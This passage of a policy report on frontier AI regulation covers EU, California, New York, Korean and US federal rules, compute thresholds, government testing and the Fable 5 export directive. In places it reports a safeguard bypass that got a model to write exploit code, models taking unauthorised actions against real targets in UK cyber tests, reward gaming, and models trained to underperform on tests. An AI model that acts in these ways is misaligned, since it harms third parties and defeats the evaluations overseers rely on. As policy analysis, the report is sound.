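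But the company still chooses the limit. The developer in the example could have set it at 80% and released the model. The AI Office would see that figure and could object, since Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks whatever limit they choose. The Office has had the power to fine developers only since August 2026, so companies have little evidence of how lenient a limit it will accept.

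California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so any risk limit the developer writes into it is binding. But the law also allows the developer to change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model exceeded its limit could therefore raise the limit, and the public might not learn of the change until after the model's release. Companies also have a reason to make few specific promises, because the state can fine them for breaking any they make.

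Despite this, lawmakers have mostly preferred frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish them. The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows how to measure R well. In the pandemic example, two competent assessors could reach expected death tolls that differed by a factor of ten. A court would struggle to enforce a limit on such an uncertain number, but it could easily establish whether a company ran a test it had promised. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, which may eventually help legislators set a sensible limit.

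That argument supports starting with frameworks, but it is a much weaker reason to require only frameworks, because some limits don't need a full estimate of risk. For example, a regulator could set a maximum success rate for attacks on a classifier and test directly whether the classifier meets it.

### Why the EU's military exclusion doesn't cover weapons risks

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state.

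The systemic risks that developers must assess still include weapons and cyberattacks. The assessment covers the harm that a model could do, whereas the act's exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone uses a system. A terrorist who asks a public chatbot how to make nerve gas isn't defending a member state, so the exclusion doesn't apply to him.

The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to banks and hospitals, and a defence ministry builds a targeting system on top of it, the targeting system falls outside the act, but the model is still covered because the developer also sells it for civilian use. The developer must assess the model's weapons and cyber risks as it would without the ministry's contract, but it doesn't have to assess whether the ministry will choose its targets well.

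A model built for one army and never sold to anyone else would probably fall entirely outside the EU AI Act, because its developer would not be putting it on the market in the ordinary sense. Lawyers could argue about this, because Article 2 excludes military AI "systems" while Article 55 governs "models".

SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Pentagon contract that prohibited a developer from publishing certain test results could therefore override the duty to publish them, even for a model that the developer also sells to the public. South Korea's act excludes AI that companies develop and use solely for defence or national security purposes, as defined in its decree.

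### Have developers outgrown the compute threshold?

Under all four laws, whether a model needs an assessment depends on the computing power that went into it. Anthropic's chief science officer gave a reason to doubt this test on 4 December 2026, disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that many had taken far fewer. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that they include models that advanced the frontier, in a post reported by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

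This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the law's duties apply model by model. If a new Claude took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, it would not be a "frontier model" under the act, however good it was at hacking. Anthropic would not have to publish a risk summary for it, report a critical incident that it caused, or include it in the quarterly summaries on internal use. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a company that did only what the law required could stop publishing them for models below the threshold.

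The problem may be worse for internal models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 points out that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Kaplan's figure covers only released models, so outsiders can't tell whether the November model falls under California's internal-use rules.

It is unclear exactly how many of the released models fall outside the law, because that depends on how computing power is counted. 机器之心 describes the figure as the computing power for a single training run. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score) or other major changes. A base model that took 7 × 10^25 operations and then received 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and pass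 the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

New York adopted California's test. The EU's count is broader because it includes other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data. South Korea counts the cumulative operations used in training. The table applies these rules to three invented models.

| Total training operations | California and New York | European Union | South Korea |
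|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered if it meets the ministry's other criteria |
| 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |

The EU's lower threshold would cover many models that California's does not, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on the model's abilities or number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it is an exception. This makes the EU's test the most robust of the four, but designation takes time, and the Commission first has to learn that an unusually capable small model exists.

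California's wording leaves another gap. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a frontier model. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold and the result is a frontier model. On a plain reading, though, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much computing power itself.

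Distillation creates a similar gap, because the student model's total doesn't include what it took to train its teacher. New York's original bill addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power.

#### What could replace it

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model at that stage.

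Kaplan's reply shows that one number is not enough, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining and can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
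| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. If a limit pushed them to rely more on reinforcement learning, flawed scoring could train their models to seek high scores or pursue the wrong goals.

He would combine benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based at the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

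Developers cannot use most of these measures to determine before training starts whether a law applies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and to favour tests that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will expand.

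A sensible change would be to use computing power or spending to decide which developers the law covers, and ability to decide which models they must assess. A developer that had once passed 10^26 operations, or had spent a set amount on training in a year, would then have to assess every model that beat the developer's previous best on an agreed set of tests. The developer would know before training that the law applied to it. Efficient training would not exempt a smaller model with unusual abilities. The tests would need to be replaced regularly, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them.

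### What the federal bills would add

Several bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Mark Warner's milder Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

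| Bill | Who would test or check | What could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers with a government licence | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House in July; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
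| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Secure AI Development Act | Not specified in the published summary | No blocking power in the published summary | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July |

The FRONTIER Act most closely resembles SB 53. It would require developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and large developers to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use. According to a July summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could thus cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

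The bill's definition of catastrophic risk may also be wider than California's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill's June draft did not require the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. If the bill does the same, a series of separate poisonings could count, though it falls outside California's definition. But the bill keeps the weakest part of the state laws, the compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July version covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations.

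#### Licensed verifiers or government evaluators

The FRONTIER Act's main addition is a system of outside assessors called independent verification organisations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license them to examine companies' practices and their responses to the risks they find. The bill also provides for annual audits and rules against conflicts of interest, and has the Government Accountability Office check whether there are enough of these organisations, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service.

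Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can replace them. Government licensing addresses this because an auditor that is lenient towards one client could lose its licence, and with it all its other clients. This works only if officials check some of the audits themselves. Otherwise, they would discover a lenient auditor only after an accident.

Annual audits are also too infrequent for companies that release several models a year. They can establish whether a developer follows its own procedures, but the developer might release a dangerous model soon after an audit. The MONITOR Act instead requires approval before each advanced model's release. This gives verifiers much more influence, and a shortage of them would delay releases.

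The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers deploy them, even internally. Government staff could use classified information about weapons, which private verifiers would often lack, and they would not depend on developers for fees. But the government would need enough people with rare skills to test models at every frontier company, and it would be judging the safety of models that its agencies want to buy.

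The same bill is the only one of the four that tries to control the pace of development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would impose a full duty to limit risk, since the government would set the standard and could block a model that failed it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the break-ins of 2026.

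The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

#### Prospects

None of these bills is law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. That bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in several areas. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which would let stricter state laws stand. Her office had not released the full text of the revision by 29 November.

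Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They are still about 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, though some sceptical Republicans may help the Democrats. A developer planning for 2027 should therefore prepare for the state and EU laws first, and treat the federal bills as a guide to what may follow.

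### Do any of these laws cover compute providers?

None of the four laws requires compute providers to assess their customers or the models on their machines. SB 53's only provision on cloud computing starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. A cloud company that also trains its own frontier models, such as Google, has duties under these laws as a developer. A cloud company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model does not become a frontier developer under California law, because it did not train the model.

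The EU AI Act affects cloud providers indirectly. Article 55 makes the developer responsible for protecting the physical infrastructure of its model, so a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider has to pass part of that duty to the provider by contract.

According to their published summaries, the four federal bills also place duties on developers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to involving compute providers, because a limit on what goes into building a model could cover computing power. To enforce that limit, CAISI would need to know how much computing power a developer had used, and the developer's own count would be hard to check.

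The existing laws already have this problem. A developer that reports 9 × 10^25 operations has far fewer obligations under California law than one that reports 1.1 × 10^26, and state officials cannot tell which figure is true. They could at least use the compute provider's billing records to check whether the lower figure was plausible. If legislators keep compute thresholds, they should require providers to confirm the totals for their largest customers, which would not reveal what those customers had trained.

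## What governments expect without a statute

No federal statute requires a developer to show the US government a frontier model before releasing it. The government relies instead on an executive order, testing agreements and a public pledge, all voluntary. Its power goes beyond these measures, because the Commerce Department can also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

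### A cyber test and a 30-day window

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create two things, the first of which is the classified cyber test that the NSA's director uses to designate "covered frontier models". Under the Federal Register text, the director consults other officials before deciding, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

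The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public release may come later, and the order doesn't limit how much later. If the government has a model for 30 days and the partners then have it for another 30, the public gets it 60 days after the government did.

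Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The framework is supposed to protect a developer's secrets, but if they leaked, the developer would have to sue under a contract or some other law. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A participating developer should therefore consider the government's access when assessing how someone might steal the model.

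Because the threshold concerns cyber abilities only, a developer whose model isn't covered has learned nothing about its other dangers.

Section 3 sets no expectations for compute providers. NSPM-11, a memorandum that President Trump issued three days later, comes closer to setting them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data centre security, which could include joint testing and technical support.

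### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

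Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed-source models that present national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a group from several agencies will review them.

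If these reports are right, the framework may cover different risks and models than the order. "National security risk" could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which the order doesn't exclude and which nobody can withdraw after release. Chinese developers probably wouldn't have volunteered their open-weight models for review anyway, but an American company that publishes its weights now has no clear way to get one.

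Asking for launch-ready models lets reviewers see the safeguards that customers will face, which they couldn't do with an early version. But by then the developer has a launch date and has probably used the model internally for weeks. A short test of an early version would catch some dangers sooner, and reviewers could still examine the finished model.

Nolan also reports that companies would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log all access and limit their own employees' use during the review. Limiting internal use would be unusual. Compute providers would also be involved, since a developer that rents its machines would need the provider's help to isolate a copy of the model and log access to it.

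It isn't clear who has joined. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director didn't name the participants when the agency said it wanted access to "all" models. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

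### Assessing a model against a secret threshold

A developer can't run a classified test on its own model, but it can reduce the uncertainty. The simplest way is to ask the government during development, as the order allows. The developer should record which version it asked about and when, because further training could change the answer.

A developer can also compare the new model with models it already knows are covered or not covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA told a developer that a model scoring 55 on the developer's own cyber tests was not covered, and that one scoring 70 was. A new model that scores 75 is probably covered, and one that scores 50 probably isn't. If the new model scores 62, the developer can't tell and should assume it is covered, because a needless review takes at most a few weeks, while wrongly skipping one could put a dangerous model on the market.

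This method assumes that the developer's tests measure roughly what the NSA's do, and that the NSA hasn't changed its threshold. A company with only one or two past answers can infer little from them, and a new company has no answers to use. Large developers can also hire people with security clearances, so secrecy is a bigger problem for small ones.

The government could solve much of this without publishing its tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or abilities, followed by the classified tests.

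A developer who knew the exact passing score could train a model to finish just below it, which is a good reason to keep the score and the test questions secret. But this risk doesn't justify hiding the kind of ability that matters, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. A developer could hardly remove that ability to avoid a review without also making the model less dangerous.

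### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had agreements with developers well before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations of models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Its remit covers AI capabilities relevant to national security in general, so it can test for dangers that the NSA's cyber threshold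 does not cover.

The agreements give CAISI access to models but no announced power to stop a release. NIST describes their effect as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could design a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but someone else would have to act. Microsoft is both a developer and a compute provider, but the announcement covers model testing and doesn't mention checks on cloud customers.

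Outsiders also learn little from the tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A developer can cite a CAISI test as evidence that someone else examined its model, but readers will usually have to take the developer's word for the result.

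### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026, Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, had shown the government its new model and had publicly welcomed the executive order. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
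| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, and switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. A law firm's briefing reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If so, and if the time ran from the letter's arrival, the deadline was 6:51 p.m. on a Friday.

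The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Export law can reach those in the US because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce issues "is-informed" letters, as the most likely authority. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

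Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

The company gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

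If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, because they could have used a cheaper model without a bypass. The account comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and the government has not published its own. But the company named the models and tasks, so Amazon's researchers could easily contradict the account if it were false.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

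The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic presents these as commitments, but in a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the end of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. At least some of what the company offered voluntarily was therefore also a condition for getting its product back.

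### Which assessment could have anticipated it?

Anthropic had anticipated a bypass, warning at launch that no safeguards were likely to be perfect, after the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours helping it attack its own. An assessment of misuse would have rated Amazon's discovery as minor, but it could not have predicted the shutdown, because it estimates what attackers will do with a model, not how officials will react to a report about that model.

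A continuity assessment would have been more useful. In one, the company starts from the loss of the service and works out who would suffer and how quickly it could respond, so nobody has to guess which law the government will use. Anthropic could have asked how long it would take to cut off one group of users while still serving everyone else. A rehearsal would have shown that it had no reliable way to do this by nationality.

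Anthropic could not fairly have been expected to foresee this exact order, which had no precedent. Collecting every user's citizenship in May to prepare for one would also have been a large intrusion on privacy for a doubtful benefit. But Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, so it had reason to plan for sudden government action. Since June, every frontier developer has had reason to plan for it too.

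Compute providers need a similar plan, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5 through their own platforms. National Law Review points out that a customer's software may call a restricted model automatically, for example if it always selects the newest version. A provider should know which customers depend on each model, what their software would fall back on, and whether the fallback is good enough for a hospital or a bank.

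Developers and officials also lacked an agreed method for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon case would score low on the draft's first two criteria. It might score high on the others, since asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws takes little skill and many people would think of it. If the scores were 1, 1, 5 and 5 out of 5, for example, adding them would give 12 out of 20, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them would give 25 out of 625, which looks trivial. Multiplication makes more sense here, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing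 new isn't dangerous, however easy it is to find. Anthropic's outline leaves open how to combine the scores, and officials and companies would have to settle that before the next dispute.

### The White House accord

The directive dealt with one model, but the accord that the leaders of six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 concerns how developers run their safety work in general.

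The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length from the accord, which sets out four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates for the four layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
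|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
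| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the promises easier to check, but their order is awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls to be audited.

The four layers leave out nuclear weapons, stolen model weights and customers who rent computing power on behalf of a hostile state, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still overlook most of what a compute provider has to assess.

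Supporters see the lack of detail as a strength. National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

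The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. Sharing test methods is usually less legally risky for competitors than agreeing on when to release products.

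### Could consumer law enforce a public promise?

The accord has no penalties, but a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

Some of the promises suit this test better than others. If a company announced that it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't, the statement would be false. If it promised "robust" controls and a model then broke into someone's network, the company could reply that robust controls sometimes fail. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a false statement of fact, unless the company never meant to keep it.

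The FTC would then have to show that the promise mattered to buyers. A bank choosing a model may well care whether an auditor has checked it, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't. Even a successful case might achieve little at first, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it violates the order.

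Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and is expected to demand documents and executives' testimony. Ferguson also helps lead a White House task force examining how existing liability laws apply to AI. But the administration prefers companies to police themselves, so they can't be sure how hard he will press the investigation. State attorneys general, who don't answer to the White House, can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

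The threat of such consumer law cases could also lead companies to make vaguer public statements, just as SB 53 gives them a reason to put few specific promises in their frameworks. The dates agreed in December help with this problem, because a company can't easily be vague about whether it has hired an auditor.

### Is voluntary review really licensing?

Critics argue that the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) bases this argument on a sequence of events. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI launched the model the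 next day. On this view, developers comply because they have seen the government restrict Anthropic's models.

OpenAI was reluctant, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Critics on the right agree with those on the left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to Nolan's outlet. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can demand concessions, which could eventually include limits on what a model can output.

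Section 3 of the order disclaims any mandatory licence. Just Security adds that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is correct as far as the order goes. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and Commerce didn't use section 3 against Anthropic. It apparently used export law, which Congress had already passed. Courts also can't stop informal pressure if the company gives in and never sues.

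The history of the testing gives defenders better evidence. Five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before Commerce sent the directive, so cooperation alone doesn't prove that companies are afraid. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Companies may also want the review because it gives them access to classified knowledge about threats and some protection from blame if something goes wrong.

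The critics' weakest claim is that refusing a review leads to export controls. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and suffered for it, and Anthropic had cooperated.

A directive has no set end date, which is a more likely reason for OpenAI to have complied than the number of lost days alone. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19 days, but on 26 June, when Fable 5 was still switched off, OpenAI couldn't know how long it would last. OpenAI's limited launch delayed general release by 13 days. If every day without general release were equally harmful, a company that cared only about lost days would accept that delay only if it thought the chance of a similar shutdown was above 13/19, or about 68%. That is a high probability to assign after one case.

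On balance, "licensing" is a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval. The term may not fit every frontier model. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, and the announcement does not suggest that officials delayed the release.

A formal licence would protect developers better in some ways, because applicants would know the criteria, get a decision by a deadline and be able to appeal. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but wants a time limit after which the developer may release the model, a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons and an appeal to another authority. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The federal bills in Congress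 would provide parts of this.

The best argument for the present flexibility is that officials can change their criteria faster than legislators can change a statute. Legislators might spend a year defining dangerous cyber abilities, and the definition could be out of date by the time they finished. But officials could stay flexible without keeping the criteria secret. They could publish a list of abilities and revise it every three months, which would still give developers notice. They would also need enough experts to apply the list. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the government had not hired enough experts and called the result "almost vibes-based".

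### British testing and Chinese guidance

The UK also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but AISI publishes much more of what it finds. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute also disclosed that it had switched off important safeguards for these tests. Publishing this was embarrassing for both the institute and the developers, but it lets other developers learn from the mistake.

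In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which gives non-binding guidance on which risks to consider. It covers AI systems that escape human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so its list of risks is wider than the cyber threshold in the US order. Chinese developers also face binding rules on services they offer to the public, and the James Madison Institute notes that the government can veto AI products for use by its citizens. Political content can keep a product off the market even if the model poses none of the risks in the framework.

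A developer may want both American and British testers to examine a model before release, since they can find different flaws. It isn't clear whether the unpublished US framework allows this, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing models with foreign governments among the unresolved issues. Until officials clarify this, a developer that has submitted a model to the US government should get written confirmation that sharing is allowed before giving it to British testers.

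## Fitting the assessment to existing compliance rules

Frontier developers and compute providers already collect much of the evidence a national security assessment needs, because other rules require them to check their customers, investors, staff and computer security. But governments wrote those rules for other purposes, so a company can comply with all of them and still miss a serious risk.

### What a company can reuse

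| Existing rules | Question they answer | What an assessment can reuse | Question they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export classification and rules on foreign staff | Does this item need a licence for this country or person? | Lists of controlled items and who can reach them | How dangerous is an item that needs no licence? |
| Sanctions screening | Is the customer, or an owner of half of it, on a blacklist? | Names, owners and payment records | What will an unlisted customer do with the service? |
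| Foreign-investment review | Could an investor gain control of the company or access to its secrets? | Shareholdings, board seats and information rights | What could a customer or thief do without owning shares? |
| FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies | Does the service protect federal data? | Tested security controls and outside assessors' findings | What can the model running on it do? |
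| US defence contract security | Does the contractor protect the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified information? | The same kinds of security evidence | Are weights outside the contract equally safe? |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Can important services withstand attacks and failures? | Supplier checks and incident procedures | Could a customer use the service to harm others? |
| UK data centre rules | Can the site keep running and resist attack? | Evidence on power, access and physical security | Who rents the chips, and for whom? |
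| Securities disclosure | What would matter to an investor? | Board oversight and estimates of financial loss | What harm would fall on the public instead? |

It is easy to apply a security certificate to systems it doesn't cover. Assessors under FedRAMP and CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme, examine only a defined set of systems. A developer might run its government chatbot on approved servers but train its next model on a research cluster that no assessor has examined. It can cite the certificate for the chatbot, but it needs new evidence for the cluster.

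The UK has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends the UK's network security rules to data centres of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. Servers at the BIS remote access threshold draw about one megawatt, so many sites may face both sets of rules. The UK rules cover site security, so an operator could comply with them while renting all its chips to a shell company.

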